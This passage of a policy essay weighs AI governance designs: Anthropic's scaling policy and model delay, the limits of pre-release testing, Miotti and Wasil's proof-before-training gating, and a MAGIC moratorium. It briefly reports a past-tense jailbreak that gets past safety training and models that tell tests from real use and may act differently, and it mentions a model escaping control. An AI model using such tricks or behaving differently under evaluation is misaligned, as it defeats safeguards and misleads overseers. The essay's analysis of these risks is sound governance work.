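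Anthropic also found that, because it was uncertain, it could make only a weak case for the rest of the industry to act. This is a serious problem for the evaluators' consortium, because its joint pauses depend on competitors accepting the evaluators' findings. Developers could agree in advance to pause when evaluators cannot rule out a dangerous ability, rather than when they confirm one. Pauses would then be more frequent, and companies would be less likely to sign.

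The objection about enforcement has held up best. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the company's original commitment to pause, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. One participant in a forum discussion of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, but nobody outside the company could stop it from changing the policy.

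Companies can hold back a model without a binding promise. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to develop stronger protections against unauthorised hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests investors do not always react badly when a company delays a model for safety.

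The delay applies to general release, as Eadicicco explains in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The delay alone would not stop Anthropic from training the model further or using it internally. Anthropic also chose the length of the delay and will judge for itself whether the new protections are good enough.

Amodei does not seem to think such voluntary steps are enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposes principles for legislation and writes that the danger depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong. Anthropic has urged the federal government to introduce pauses in training. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company's October roadmap also suggested that rules against releasing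 dangerous models might need to be combined with measures on the pace of research. Anthropic, which helped introduce responsible scaling policies, has therefore moved some way towards its critics, though a temporary pause is much milder than a ban outside MAGIC.

### How much does a passed test prove?

Miotti and Wasil's objection to the tests has also held up well. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which a model's test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world.

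A test may not measure the ability it is meant to. On a multiple-choice test, for example, a model can sometimes find the right answer by a shortcut without having the skill. Some dangerous abilities are also hard to test safely, because the evaluator would have to ask the model to do part of the work of making a weapon.

A model may also behave badly despite good test scores. In one experiment, researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

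Nobody can anticipate every way a model might fail. Researchers got past some models' safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Testers who had not thought of this could have concluded that the safeguards worked.

Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each, so tests can miss a dangerous ability.

Evaluators may also underestimate a model because they give it too little compute. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, lists evaluations that use only a fraction of the compute available to a model in real use. A criminal with a large budget could let a model work for longer and get much more from it than its evaluators did. On some benchmarks, models now outperform the experts who grade them, which makes the models' mistakes harder to spot.

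No reliable figure exists for how often tests before release miss dangerous abilities. Calculating one would require knowing every ability that testers missed, including those nobody has found yet. Known failures of testing mostly concern everyday reliability. In a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, for example, models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. Such cases show that testing misses important faults, but they provide little evidence of how often it would miss the dangers MAGIC is meant to prevent.

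A calculation with invented numbers shows what a passed test is worth. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous ability, and the tests find such an ability 60% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The chance that a model has the ability even though it passed is:

(0.10 × 0.40) ÷ (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90) ≈ 4%

The tests have cut the risk by more than half, which is very useful if the developer can repair the damage from a missed fault. But a 4% chance of an irreversible disaster would still be far too high. Whether testing can replace a ban therefore depends as much on how bad the worst outcome is as on how good the tests are.

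Better tests may not arrive in time. Daws's *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute published guidance in October 2026 on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models. But a UN scientific panel had warned in July that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio, the panel's co-chair, as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

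However, unclear evidence does not automatically favour a ban. Bengio and colleagues point out that governments that act too early may lock in measures that do not work. A compute limit could fail in this way if it stopped safe research in large data centres while dangerous abilities appeared in smaller models.

### Proof before training

Miotti and Wasil propose "gating critical experiments" as an alternative to responsible scaling policies. Before training a system above the danger threshold, a company would have to present positive evidence that the system would be safe, well understood and controllable. Government inspectors would check the evidence, and the company would have to satisfy them again before releasing the system to the public.

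Miotti and Wasil suggest that a company might have to show that it can explain how its system reaches conclusions, knows every fact the system has learned, can block the system's access to some of those facts, and can guarantee that the system would never produce certain content. These are only examples, but they are far beyond what any developer could do with a frontier model in 2023.

The company would also have to keep the risk below a numerical limit, as in nuclear regulation. The American limit that Miotti and Wasil cite is more precisely a goal, set in 1986, that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of dying from cancer. About one American in 550 dies of cancer each year, so the goal allows an added risk of about one in 550,000 a year.

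For a disaster that would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying is the same as the chance of the disaster. An equally strict limit would therefore allow a chance of extinction of about one in 550,000 a year. Nobody could show this by running the system and waiting. If the yearly chance of disaster is p, the chance of getting through n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below the limit, a regulator would need this result:

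(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≈ 3 ÷ p ≈ 1.65 million years

Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of an accident without waiting for accidents to happen. They measure how often pumps, valves and other parts fail, then work out which combinations of failures would cause an accident. If an accident requires three independent safeguards to fail, and each has a one in 100 chance of failing, the risk is one in a million.

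Nobody can yet do this calculation for a frontier model. Its parts do not each have a separate, known function, as a pump does, and one flaw might defeat several safeguards at once. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot provide robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviour. Most companies' policies contain no explicit numerical limit on risk. Miotti and Wasil acknowledged that experts do not know how to show that a system is safe, and this is still true.

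If regulators applied the rule strictly, it would effectively ban everything above the danger threshold. That threshold is lower than the moratorium threshold, so the ban would be wider than the one Miotti and Wasil openly propose. They suggest that companies might have to explore new ways of producing the evidence, but they do not say what regulators should do if none works.

Regulators could accept weaker evidence, such as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Some developers' policies already refer to safety cases. Before training begins, however, there is no model to test, so a company would have to argue from its earlier models and its plans for controlling the new one. An unexpected ability in the new model could prove that argument wrong.

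Gating therefore changes what happens when evaluations are inconclusive, but it doesn't remove the need for them or make them more accurate. A company with inconclusive results can usually continue under a responsible scaling policy, but has to wait under Miotti and Wasil's rule. This difference matters when the evidence is as unclear as Anthropic found it to be in biology. The delay would also give companies a strong reason to fund better safety research, because they could not train a larger model without it.

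### How the designs could fit together

Hausenloy and colleagues themselves call an auditing body complementary to MAGIC. They also think human oversight and evaluation can largely control models below the frontier, because these models act under supervision. That was a reasonable description of such models in 2023, but companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, so evaluators would have more to do below the moratorium threshold than Hausenloy and colleagues assumed.

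The evaluators' consortium would fit most easily between the two thresholds. In that range, Miotti and Wasil want regulators certified by MAGIC to review companies' evidence, and those regulators would need skilled testers. The consortium could provide the testers and assign them to companies. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors admit that developers could avoid testing under their plan, but inspectors who tracked chips could find those developers.

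Evaluators could also help members decide where to set the moratorium threshold. If they found a dangerous ability in a model just below the threshold, members would have a reason to lower it. If several larger models built inside MAGIC proved harmless, members could consider raising it. The evaluators would need to be independent of MAGIC, because otherwise MAGIC would supply the evidence for keeping its own monopoly.

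Governments that will not accept a ban now could agree on one that starts only if evaluators reach a specified finding. For example, they could stop all training runs above a certain size if several evaluators could not rule out that a model would escape its developer's control. This would be easier to accept than MAGIC because it would cost companies little until then. The evaluators would need to agree in advance which tests count, since a developer could otherwise keep asking for more.

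The weakness of this plan is that at least one company would already have the dangerous model when the ban began. Other developers might be only months behind, while a system for tracking chips and inspecting data centres could take years to build. Governments would have to start building it before they knew whether they would need the ban.
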